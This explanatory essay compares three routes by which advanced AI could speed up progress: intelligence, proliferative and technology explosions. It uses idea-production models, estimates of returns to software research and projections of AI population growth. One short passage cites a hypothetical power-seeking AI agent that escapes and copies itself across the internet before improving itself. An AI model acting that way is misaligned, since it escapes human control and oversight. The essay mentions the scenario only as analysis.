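# Intelligence Explosion, Proliferative Explosion and Technology Explosion: Three Ways Advanced AI Could Speed Up Progress

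## Three routes to fast change, and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the work of science, engineering and building new AI systems. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and economists have asked whether AI could make change far faster than people are used to, and they often call such rapid change an "explosion". The word has at least three meanings, which differ in what grows.

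In an intelligence explosion, individual AI systems rapidly become more capable because AI does the work of improving AI, and each improvement makes it better at that work. In a proliferative explosion, capable AI spreads in enormous quantities and reaches more of the world, so life changes fast even if no single system is smarter than it was the year before. In a technology explosion, progress speeds up across many fields of science and technology at once, and for a long time.

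Each explosion can happen without the other two, at least in theory. To picture an intelligence explosion alone, suppose a company runs a single copy of an AI system on a fixed set of computers and uses it only to improve its own software. After a year, the system solves problems that no human expert can, but hospitals and factories carry on as before because the company hasn't copied it or put it to any other use.

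Now suppose a model is about as good as a competent bookkeeper and doesn't improve for three years. During that time, its owner fills one data centre after another, and the number of working copies goes from ten thousand to a billion. Clerical work changes radically, but this is only a proliferative explosion, because the copies neither improve nor do research. For a technology explosion by itself, imagine that the world's laboratories share a single program that predicts how a new molecule or alloy will behave. The program doesn't change for thirty years and nobody needs a second copy, but chemistry, medicine, energy and electronics advance at five times their old pace because researchers no longer lose months to dead ends.

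The three routes are unlikely to stay this separate in practice, because more copies of an AI can do more research, and new technology includes new computer chips. Still, evidence for one route is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, the existence of a billion AI bookkeepers would not be evidence that AI had begun to improve AI.

### Where the names come from

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for machines that design better machines, and it has kept roughly that meaning. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, uses it in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for the rapid rise in AI capabilities that might follow once AI systems can design and build more capable ones.

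Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines the recent term "technology explosion" as "a large and sustained increase in society's rate of technological progress", perhaps enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. It uses a separate term, "industrial explosion", for robots and factories that build more of themselves, which is proliferation in physical form. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) had earlier used a similar phrase, "technological explosion", to mean only that computers were becoming both faster and more numerous.

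The term "proliferative explosion" is rare, and writers who discuss the idea mostly use other names for it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested "population explosion" for a rapidly growing population of AI systems that do AI research, a possibility he found in a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AGI takeoff dynamics intelligence vs quantity explosion*, uses "quantity explosion". Its example is a power-seeking AI agent of about human level that copies itself across the internet before trying to improve itself, because self-improvement would take a great deal of specialised computing power and data and might break it or alter its goals. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "labour explosion" for growth in the amount of work that AI does. None of these is an exact synonym, since AI can multiply through a company renting out a million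 copies of a model as well as through an agent escaping and duplicating itself, and the copies need not be researchers.

Writers often fail to separate the three scenarios. Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that people often call a rapid move to superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) an "explosion", and cited Dewey's *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015). The term "fast takeoff" doesn't specify what takes off either. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *intelligence explosion* first applies the term to a machine that gets fast, steady returns from improving its own cognitive powers, then extends it to a machine that seizes all the computing power on the internet, or one that solves protein folding and builds tiny computers. These extensions add growth in quantity and a leap in technology, respectively.

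Surveys have the same problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers about an argument for an "intelligence explosion": if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI. That describes a technology explosion with an intelligence explosion inside it, so we can't tell which of the two a respondent who agreed had in mind. Respondents typically gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, as in two earlier surveys. The median fell to 10% for the narrower question of whether AI would be vastly better than humans two years after reaching human level. The two-year deadline surely explains part of that gap, but the narrower subject may also contribute.

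### Cleverer, faster or more numerous

Chalmers also distinguished between ability and speed. His "speed explosion" starts from the observation that processors double in speed at regular intervals, say every two years. Once human-level AI systems design the processors, each doubling takes two years of *their* working time and makes them work twice as fast. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The total time for an infinite series of these doublings is four years.

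A speed explosion alone doesn't make AI more intelligent, because Chalmers stipulates that more speed, with nothing else changed, does not count as more intelligence. Each generation of AI could also be more intelligent than the last without running any faster, so he concludes that the two explosions are "logically independent of each other". But he thinks they would work well together. If every two years of machine work produced a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. Physical limits would stop the real process before it got that far, but Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are near those limits.

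Hutter added a thought experiment that shows how speed differs from intelligence. In it, a society of simulated people runs on a computer that keeps getting faster. If everything inside the simulation speeds up uniformly, the inhabitants' thoughts and surroundings speed up together, so the only change they could notice is that the outside world appears to slow down.

To compare the three routes, we can mostly treat extra speed as extra copies. A system that runs ten times as fast does about as much in a day as ten ordinary copies. However, while ten copies can read ten books at once, only the faster system can finish a proof ten times sooner if each step depends on the one before.

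This distinction matters for reading the technical literature because many models of an "intelligence explosion" do not track intelligence. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that they often track efficiency, meaning how much work AI of a given ability gets out of a given amount of computing. Total AI labour is then computing power multiplied by efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same machines do the work of twice as many researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion. Such models combine two routes, since AI makes the improvements, as in an intelligence explosion, but the workforce grows, as in a proliferative explosion. Ord regards them as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do some of both.

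### Compute, training and inference

AI developers use compute, or computing power, for training and inference. In training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a vast set of examples until the model performs well. Training largely determines how capable the model is. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to write and test a program. The compute available for inference limits the AI population, which is the number of copies of a model that can work at once.

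Suppose a company has one million chips and a model that needs 100 chips per copy, so it can run 10,000 copies. If better software halves the need to 50 chips, it can run 20,000. If it then adds another million chips, it can run 40,000. Hutter drew a physical version of this contrast between an "inward" explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, and an "outward" one, which turns ever more matter into computers of fixed efficiency.

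Better algorithms save compute in training too, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for the amount of raw compute that the old methods would have needed for the same result. According to Forethought's 2025 figures, the raw compute in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while new algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. These rates multiply, so effective training compute grew more than tenfold a year.

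A developer with more effective compute can run more copies at the same level of ability, or fewer, more capable ones. It can also give each copy longer to think, which uses inference compute to improve the answers and blurs the division between the two options. Forethought argues that a given number of smarter AI systems will often achieve far more than twice as many of the old ones. If so, a count of copies understates the growth of research effort, meaning the total research work of people and AI, measured in equivalent human researchers.

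### A high level, fast growth and accelerating growth

People call a situation "explosive" when a quantity is large, is growing fast, or is growing at an increasing rate. A country with ten million AI systems has a high level of AI, but if it also had ten million last year, the number isn't growing. The difference between growth and accelerating growth is easier to miss.

| Kind of growth | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Growth in each step |
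|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 100% every time |
| Super-exponential | 10 | 20 | 80 | 640 | 10,240 | 100%, 300%, 700%, 1,500% |

Linear growth adds the same amount at each step, so its percentage rate falls. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at each step, so its percentage rate stays constant, though people loosely say it accelerates because the amounts it adds get bigger. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. All three rows look identical after one step, so a short run of data may not show which kind of growth is happening. Super-exponential growth can reach infinity on some date, as the speed explosion does, but it doesn't have to. Ord reserves the term "singular growth" for growth that does.

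Definitions of an explosion differ in how much acceleration they require. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a strict definition of a "software intelligence explosion", which is one driven by better AI software. AI progress must eventually raise the growth rate of technology and keep raising it at a sustained proportional rate. Steady exponential growth doesn't qualify, however fast it is. Forethought defines a technology explosion more loosely, as a large and sustained increase in the rate of technological progress. If technology had improved by 2% a year and then improved by 20% a year ever after, that would qualify, even though the new growth is only exponential. Someone can therefore consistently expect a technology explosion and deny that growth will keep accelerating.

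### How research effort becomes technology

Whether growth comes out linear, exponential or faster depends on how research turns into progress. Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the idea production function. In Ord's notation it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is research effort, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

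The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding, which economists call "stepping on toes". Twice as many researchers working at the same time make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make twice the progress (the square root of four).

The exponent β, which is above zero, represents ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. If β were zero, a fixed staff could keep technology growing exponentially, since every advance would make the staff proportionately more productive. If β is 1, the growing difficulty cancels out this productivity gain, and a fixed staff adds the same amount of technology each year.

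If λ = 0.5, β = 1 and δ = 1, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, 100 researchers add 10 units in every step, which gives the linear row in the table above. The exponential row requires additions of 10, 20, 40 and 80 units, which take 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 researchers, so the staff must quadruple each time technology doubles. The super-exponential row requires 100 researchers, then 3,600, then 313,600, and about 92 million in the fourth step. Forethought estimates that the world has roughly ten million working human researchers and that total research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

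Hiring could not achieve that last path, which is why AI changes the problem. In Jones's account, technology grew exponentially in the past because it let the population grow exponentially, which supplied more researchers. Software that can do research could increase that supply much faster than births and universities do. A proliferative explosion raises L directly by adding more copies of AI. In an intelligence explosion, A is the quality of AI, and raising A also raises L because better AI does more research. In a technology explosion, A is technology in general, and L may grow through more researchers, better ones, or both.

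The equation leaves out laboratories, machinery and the time that experiments take. Its results are also only as good as the measure used for A. Copies are easy to count, but Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what A should represent when the subject is intelligence, because there is no agreed measure of intelligence. Researchers instead use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by the share a system solves. That share cannot exceed 100%, so a benchmark cannot measure any further improvement once a system solves every task. Efficiency has no such limit in sight and is far easier to quantify, which helps to explain why models of an intelligence explosion are so often really models of labour.

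## Intelligence explosion: AI that improves AI

I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in a single paragraph in 1965. It concerns an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. In steps, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
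3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would "then unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The premises do support the claim that the machine could design better machines, since people designed it and it could presumably improve on its own design. But an explosion requires the improvement to continue, and that doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose the machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and the next two score 115 and 117.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. If the gains instead stay equal but each successor takes twice as long to design as the one before, progress keeps slowing.

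Good also compared the machine with individual people, whereas real AI systems come from companies with thousands of staff and enormous data centres. A machine that outperforms every individual engineer might still add little to what they achieve together. Later versions of the argument avoid this problem by assuming many copies of the AI.

Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, compared Good's reasoning with the history of computer chess. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) rose in nearly a straight line. Whether this means that huge increases in input brought only modest increases in ability depends on how ability is measured. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead gives a player an expected score of 64%, and each further 100 points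 multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. The chess record therefore can't settle whether Good's last step holds.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the gap in Good's argument as the main question. He asks how much more intellectual work an AI gets back when it spends its intellectual work on getting more or faster computers, or better algorithms, and calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He also quotes Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", the condition that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

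Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. It rose that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each cycle takes and how much each cycle adds.

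Yudkowsky warns that this is an illustration and that AI need not resemble uranium. The chain reaction in a reactor with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, while growth in the strongest versions of the intelligence explosion is super-exponential.

He then sketches what different returns would mean for AI. Low returns would lead to an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems require a search through exponentially many possibilities, so an AI's improvement may grow only with the logarithm of its effort. A million units of work might then yield six units of improvement, and reinvesting those six would add almost nothing. In that case, even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would.

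With returns slightly above break-even, Yudkowsky expects an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy and no single system matters much. With much higher returns, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky defends the case for high returns, which draws on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence doesn't seem to have become exponentially harder to improve. People could also never use the profits from inventing farming, science and computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

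The evolutionary evidence is thin, and Yudkowsky himself calls his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection also works very differently from engineering, so a problem that was easy for one could be hard for the other.

His argument from computer chips is better. Chips improved exponentially for decades while the engineers' brains stayed the same. He argues that if the engineers ran on the chips, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, progress should be faster than the old trend. Anyone who thinks that growing difficulty would prevent this has to explain why it didn't prevent exponential progress by humans.

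But one possible explanation is that the number of human engineers also grew. Suppose that every time research effort doubles, chips improve by slightly less than a doubling. A workforce that grows exponentially will still produce exponential progress, but an AI workforce that grows only through its own improvements will slow down. We therefore need to compare the growth of output with the growth of effort. Yudkowsky has some evidence that output grew faster, since Intel's research spending grew exponentially but computing power doubled more quickly.

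### How software could improve itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes a stronger case than Good's while assuming less. It assumes only AI that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers, not a machine far beyond human ability. It also holds the number of chips fixed, so all progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and the programs that help a model use tools.

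Such a company would have a large AI workforce from the start, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. The number of copies could overstate how much research they would do. If the first capable systems had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until better software reduced the computing power they needed.

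Human researchers were already improving AI software quickly. The compute needed for training was falling roughly threefold a year, which means it halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running a model of a given standard had halved about every 3.6 months. Forethought took 6 months as the doubling time for efficiency, and guessed that a very large number of AI researchers could cut this to a month or two. In Jones's equation with λ = 0.6, cutting it from six months to one would take about 20 times as much research effort.

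After this initial jump, progress could speed up further or slow down. Forethought illustrates both with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling. If that pattern continued without limit, efficiency would reach infinity after eight months.

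### The mathematics of the software loop

The same result follows from Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β). Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the compute available to run AI researchers. If AI does all the research, total research effort is compute multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, meaning the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

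Here, r always means the ratio λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ = β, but they otherwise differ. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table shows the results for λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of six months.

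| β | r | First five doublings, in months | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Total gain after 2 years | Total gain after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 6.0, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6 | 81% | about 100-fold | infinite after 32 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.0, 5.6, 5.2, 4.9, 4.5 | 93% | 23-fold | about 2,100-fold |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 100% | 16-fold | 256-fold |
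| 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.0, 6.7, 7.4, 8.2, 9.1 | 111% | 11-fold | 66-fold |

In theory, growth with an r of 1.2 reaches infinity after about seven and a half years, while growth with an r of 0.8 never does. But after two years, the results differ by only a factor of two, which noisy measurements could easily hide.

Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Forethought left crowding out of these examples, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. With crowding, doubling times shrink or grow more gradually. When r is 2, for example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before if there is no crowding, and 81% as long if λ is 0.6.

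Physical limits would keep real progress from becoming infinite, but we can use the equation to work out whether progress would speed up or slow down before it reached those limits.

Because A is efficiency, this is still a model of what Ord calls a labour explosion, and he concludes that nobody has yet properly modelled an *intelligence* explosion. Forethought tries to include greater ability by counting an improvement as a doubling if it raises AI's total intellectual output as much as doubling efficiency would. This is reasonable for routine work, where one better programmer might replace two ordinary ones. It's harder to apply to discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would make, which are the cases Good's argument was about.

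### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from human research, before AI does any of the work. In Jones's equation, if research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at r times that rate, so software doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought compared a typical improvement of 28% a year across many kinds of algorithm with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4. It advised readers to take this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

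The most careful estimates come from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden jumps. Its best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers measure the effect of each change to it. The paper converts the measured improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

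Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r at 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly too low for an explosion, but given the uncertainty, the true value could be above 1.

The other estimates cover computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error), linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of limits) and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once). For each field, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. They started with a wide range of plausible values and updated it using this single data point.

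| Field | What became more efficient | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Running the program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Running the program | Number of authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training the model | Number of authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning from limited data | Number of authors | 1.6 |
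| SAT solvers | Running the program | Number of authors | 3.5 |

The range often quoted for these results, 0.8 to 3.5, is the spread of the central estimates across five fields. The uncertainty within a field can be just as important. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentiles run from 0.8 to 2.4. None of the estimates above 1 is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, where the data are best, and concludes that the evidence for an explosion from software alone is not strong. Still, returns in software look much higher than in the economy as a whole, where Epoch AI's estimate is about 0.25.

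Forethought argues that these figures leave out important kinds of progress. Improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, combine with better training methods and might double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Forethought therefore guessed that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for their experiments, which an AI workforce with a fixed set of chips would not have.

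Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments in 2025, and Forethought reports their estimate of r as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. With λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of six months, the next two doublings would take 11 and 21 months if r were 0.4. If r were 3.6, the model would reach infinity in less than two years.

### What the estimates leave uncertain

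More data would help only if researchers knew what to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that research effort in computer chess could mean the people who work on the best chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the smaller group usually grows much faster, which makes r look lower. They often found that no measure of effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. The data therefore barely constrain the equation, though this doesn't mean that research is useless.

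The Stockfish estimate has a related problem because it measures effort by the number of tests, which use computer time. It may therefore reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to thought, and thought is what an AI workforce would supply in abundance. In other fields, compute grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger experiments.

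The output that researchers measured also differs from the output in the equation. The same chips can hold more AI researchers only if the software takes less compute to *run*. The computer vision figure measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs. Progress of those kinds might help indirectly, by making it possible to train more capable systems, but it doesn't multiply the workforce as the equation requires.

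Even a perfect estimate of r wouldn't show how quickly progress would accelerate, because that depends on λ and β separately. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an r of about 1.25 from Epoch AI's work and assumes that λ is 0.4, which implies a β of 0.32. In a closed software loop, these values would make each doubling take about 95% as long as the last. With the same r and no crowding, each would take 87% as long.

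Finally, r can change, and it must eventually fall to zero because research can't improve software that is already as good as the hardware allows. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at levels of ability that nobody has reached yet. He would still count returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the existing data are too weak and the models too unreliable to advance the debate much further, and that researchers should run targeted experiments instead. The current estimates make a software explosion plausible but not much more likely than a fizzle.

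### Better chips and more chips

Software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops:

- **Software:** AI writes better AI software. The main delay is training a new model, which took about three months in 2025, though smaller improvements are quicker.
- **Chip technology:** AI designs better computer chips, which can train and run better AI. Factories need many months to adopt a new design and produce enough of the chips.
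- **Chip production:** AI and robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining the materials to building the factories. New factories take years.

Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop will accelerate progress by itself once AI has taken over the work, which reflects estimates of r around 1.

For chip technology, it gives about 65%. Historically, each doubling of research and development on chips brought about five doublings in the amount of computing that a dollar buys, an r of 5. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives figures that lead to such a ratio. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, or about twenty. Acceleration is less certain than an r of 5 suggests, because AI would supply only the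 intellectual part of the research, not automatically more laboratories and equipment, and because chips are closer to their physical limits than they used to be.

Forethought gives the chip production loop the best odds, about 80%. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. This alone gives exponential growth, and even a small improvement in the robots' design would make it accelerate. Scarce raw materials could hold growth back, although new technology has usually more than made up for shortages.

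The loops can also work together. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate would be above 80%. The 75% figure suggests that Forethought expects them to succeed or fail together to some extent, for example because both depend on how much research AI can do without extra equipment. These odds are rough judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

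The feedback loops most likely to accelerate progress have the longest delays, so they would produce the most gradual acceleration. They are also less purely intelligence explosions, because companies can use the extra compute to run more copies of the AI they already have. A loop that produces more chips of the same kind is largely a proliferative explosion.

This affects how to read 80,000 Hours' claim that the hardware loop has stronger evidence than the software loop. Part of that evidence is that leading AI companies were increasing their compute three- to fourfold each year while their revenue grew four- to fivefold, which gave them more money for chips. This growth is good evidence that AI can pay for its own spread. But it would look the same if human engineers designed every chip and wrote every algorithm, so it is weak evidence that AI can drive its own improvement.

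## Proliferative explosion: many copies of capable AI

AI could change the world quickly even without improving itself. Once a developer has trained a capable model, it can copy the model for almost nothing, and every copy starts work with all the skills of the original.

If training costs $1 billion, the training cost per copy is $1 million when the developer runs 1,000 copies and $1,000 when it runs a million. Human experts don't get cheaper in this way. Each new surgeon takes about thirty years to raise and train, regardless of how many have already been trained.

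Each copy still needs chips and electricity to run. If AI can do an expert's job, a shortage of experts becomes a shortage of computing power, which chip factories can relieve faster than universities can train new experts.

### How fast the AI population could grow

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought estimated how fast the number of AI copies could grow if each copy's ability stayed the same. They put the growth of inference compute at about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Revenue at the major AI companies was at least doubling each year, and each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before, which together imply a similar growth rate.

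They estimate that efficiency grows about tenfold a year. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, it cost $20 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Less than three years later, it cost about $0.04 to process as many tokens with a model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge.

Multiplying the two rates gives an AI population that grows 25-fold a year. Suppose it starts at 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert, while the world has 10 million human researchers. The AI population has to grow 100-fold to catch up, so the time t in years is:

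25^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 25 ≈ 1.43

That is about 17 months. The AI researchers would add 1% to the human workforce at the start, 5% after six months, 25% after a year and 625% after two years. Steady exponential growth could therefore look like a sudden jump to anyone who watched only the total workforce.

The table shows what happens if either rate is halved, so that compute or efficiency takes two years to grow as much as it did in one.

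| Case | Inference compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | AI population, per year | Time from 100,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's 2025 rates | 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 25-fold | 17 months |
| Compute grows half as fast | 1.6-fold | 10-fold | 16-fold | 20 months |
| Efficiency grows half as fast | 2.5-fold | 3.2-fold | 8-fold | 27 months |
| Both grow half as fast | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 5-fold | 34 months |

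Halving the yearly multipliers themselves, to 1.25 and 5, would make the time 30 months. Even the slowest case in the table takes less than three years. Its fivefold growth matches Forethought's conservative scenario for the decade after AI research effort equals that of humans.

Efficiency has the larger effect but is the less certain of the two rates. A cheap model that matches GPT-3.5 on a test of knowledge may not match it on a long project, and prices depend on profit margins as well as costs. Forethought also offers a theoretical argument: effective training compute was growing more than tenfold a year, and doubling it very roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But a note in the same paper gives a less favourable ratio, with four times as much effective training compute needed to halve the running cost. A tenfold increase would then cut running costs only about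 threefold, which leads to the 27-month result.

The calculation also assumes that research keeps a constant share of inference compute, and that developers use all their gains to run more copies instead of smarter ones. But it leaves out improvements made after training, which Forethought thinks could raise the growth rate to 75-fold a year.

The 25-fold figure only partly reflects proliferation, because it includes efficiency gains from research that AI might do itself. If efficiency stopped improving and only the number of chips grew, the AI researchers would need about five years to catch up.

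### Copies that pay for more copies

AI can help to pay for its own spread. Suppose that each copy earns v dollars a year after running costs, and its owner spends a share s of this on new hardware. The hardware for one more copy costs c dollars, and a share d of all hardware wears out each year. The AI population then grows each year by:

g = s × v / c − d

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives figures for estimating c. Its central estimate is that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and hardware that fast cost about $15,000 at the time. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency and did as much as an average American worker, explosive growth would be plausible even if hardware never got cheaper. At a higher estimate of 10^16 operations per second, the hardware would cost $150,000, and explosive growth would look unlikely at those prices.

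Suppose that a copy earns $60,000 a year, its owner reinvests a quarter of that, and a fifth of the hardware wears out each year. If the hardware for each copy costs $15,000, the population grows by 80% a year. If it costs $150,000, the population shrinks by 10% a year, because the reinvested money doesn't cover the cost of replacing worn-out chips. However, hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate $150,000 would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

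If earnings and hardware prices stay constant, this growth is exponential. If hardware keeps getting cheaper, the growth rate rises, even if human engineers make all the improvements.

The loop weakens if the copies run out of well-paid work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a precedent from before industrialisation, when the number of workers could grow but the amount of land could not. The population rose until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. In the industrial age, machines multiplied and labour became scarce, which raised wages. AI would make labour easy to multiply again. If copies competed until an extra one earned only its running costs, v would fall to zero, leaving nothing to reinvest.

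Shortages can break the loop too. If chip factories or power stations can't expand, extra spending raises the price of hardware instead of buying more of it. A growing AI population doesn't prove that the loop is working, since investors may be paying for chips that the copies' earnings could never cover.

The whole economy could keep growing even if wages fell. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which AI becomes a perfect substitute for human labour. Wages collapse, but economic growth rises from about 2% a year to 18%. Output then doubles roughly every four years, which is extremely fast by historical standards, but the growth rate stays constant.

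### Hanson's emulations and Karnofsky's Duplicator

The economist Robin Hanson has studied what an economy of copied workers might look like. The workers he describes are emulations, or "ems", which are computer simulations of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and work as those people would. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that scanning one brain and copying the result a thousand times would take fewer resources than scanning a thousand brains.

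In a 2008 blog post, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson described how ems might arrive. He assumed that no other form of machine intelligence existed and that many groups would compete to build the first em. In his scenario, dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars.

The first em might cost far more than a human worker, but engineers would find shortcuts that made ems much cheaper. Once an em cost less than a worker's wages in some profession, a company would start selling copies. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. Ems would then help design better chips and cheaper ems. Hanson expects the economy to settle into a new, faster exponential rate of growth, because the easy improvements would run out, as they have after earlier breakthroughs.

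In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that ems would earn only enough to pay for their upkeep, since owners could always make more. Copies of the same person would form clans, and some ems would run a thousand times as fast as a human brain. The economy might double every month, and retired humans would live off their investments.

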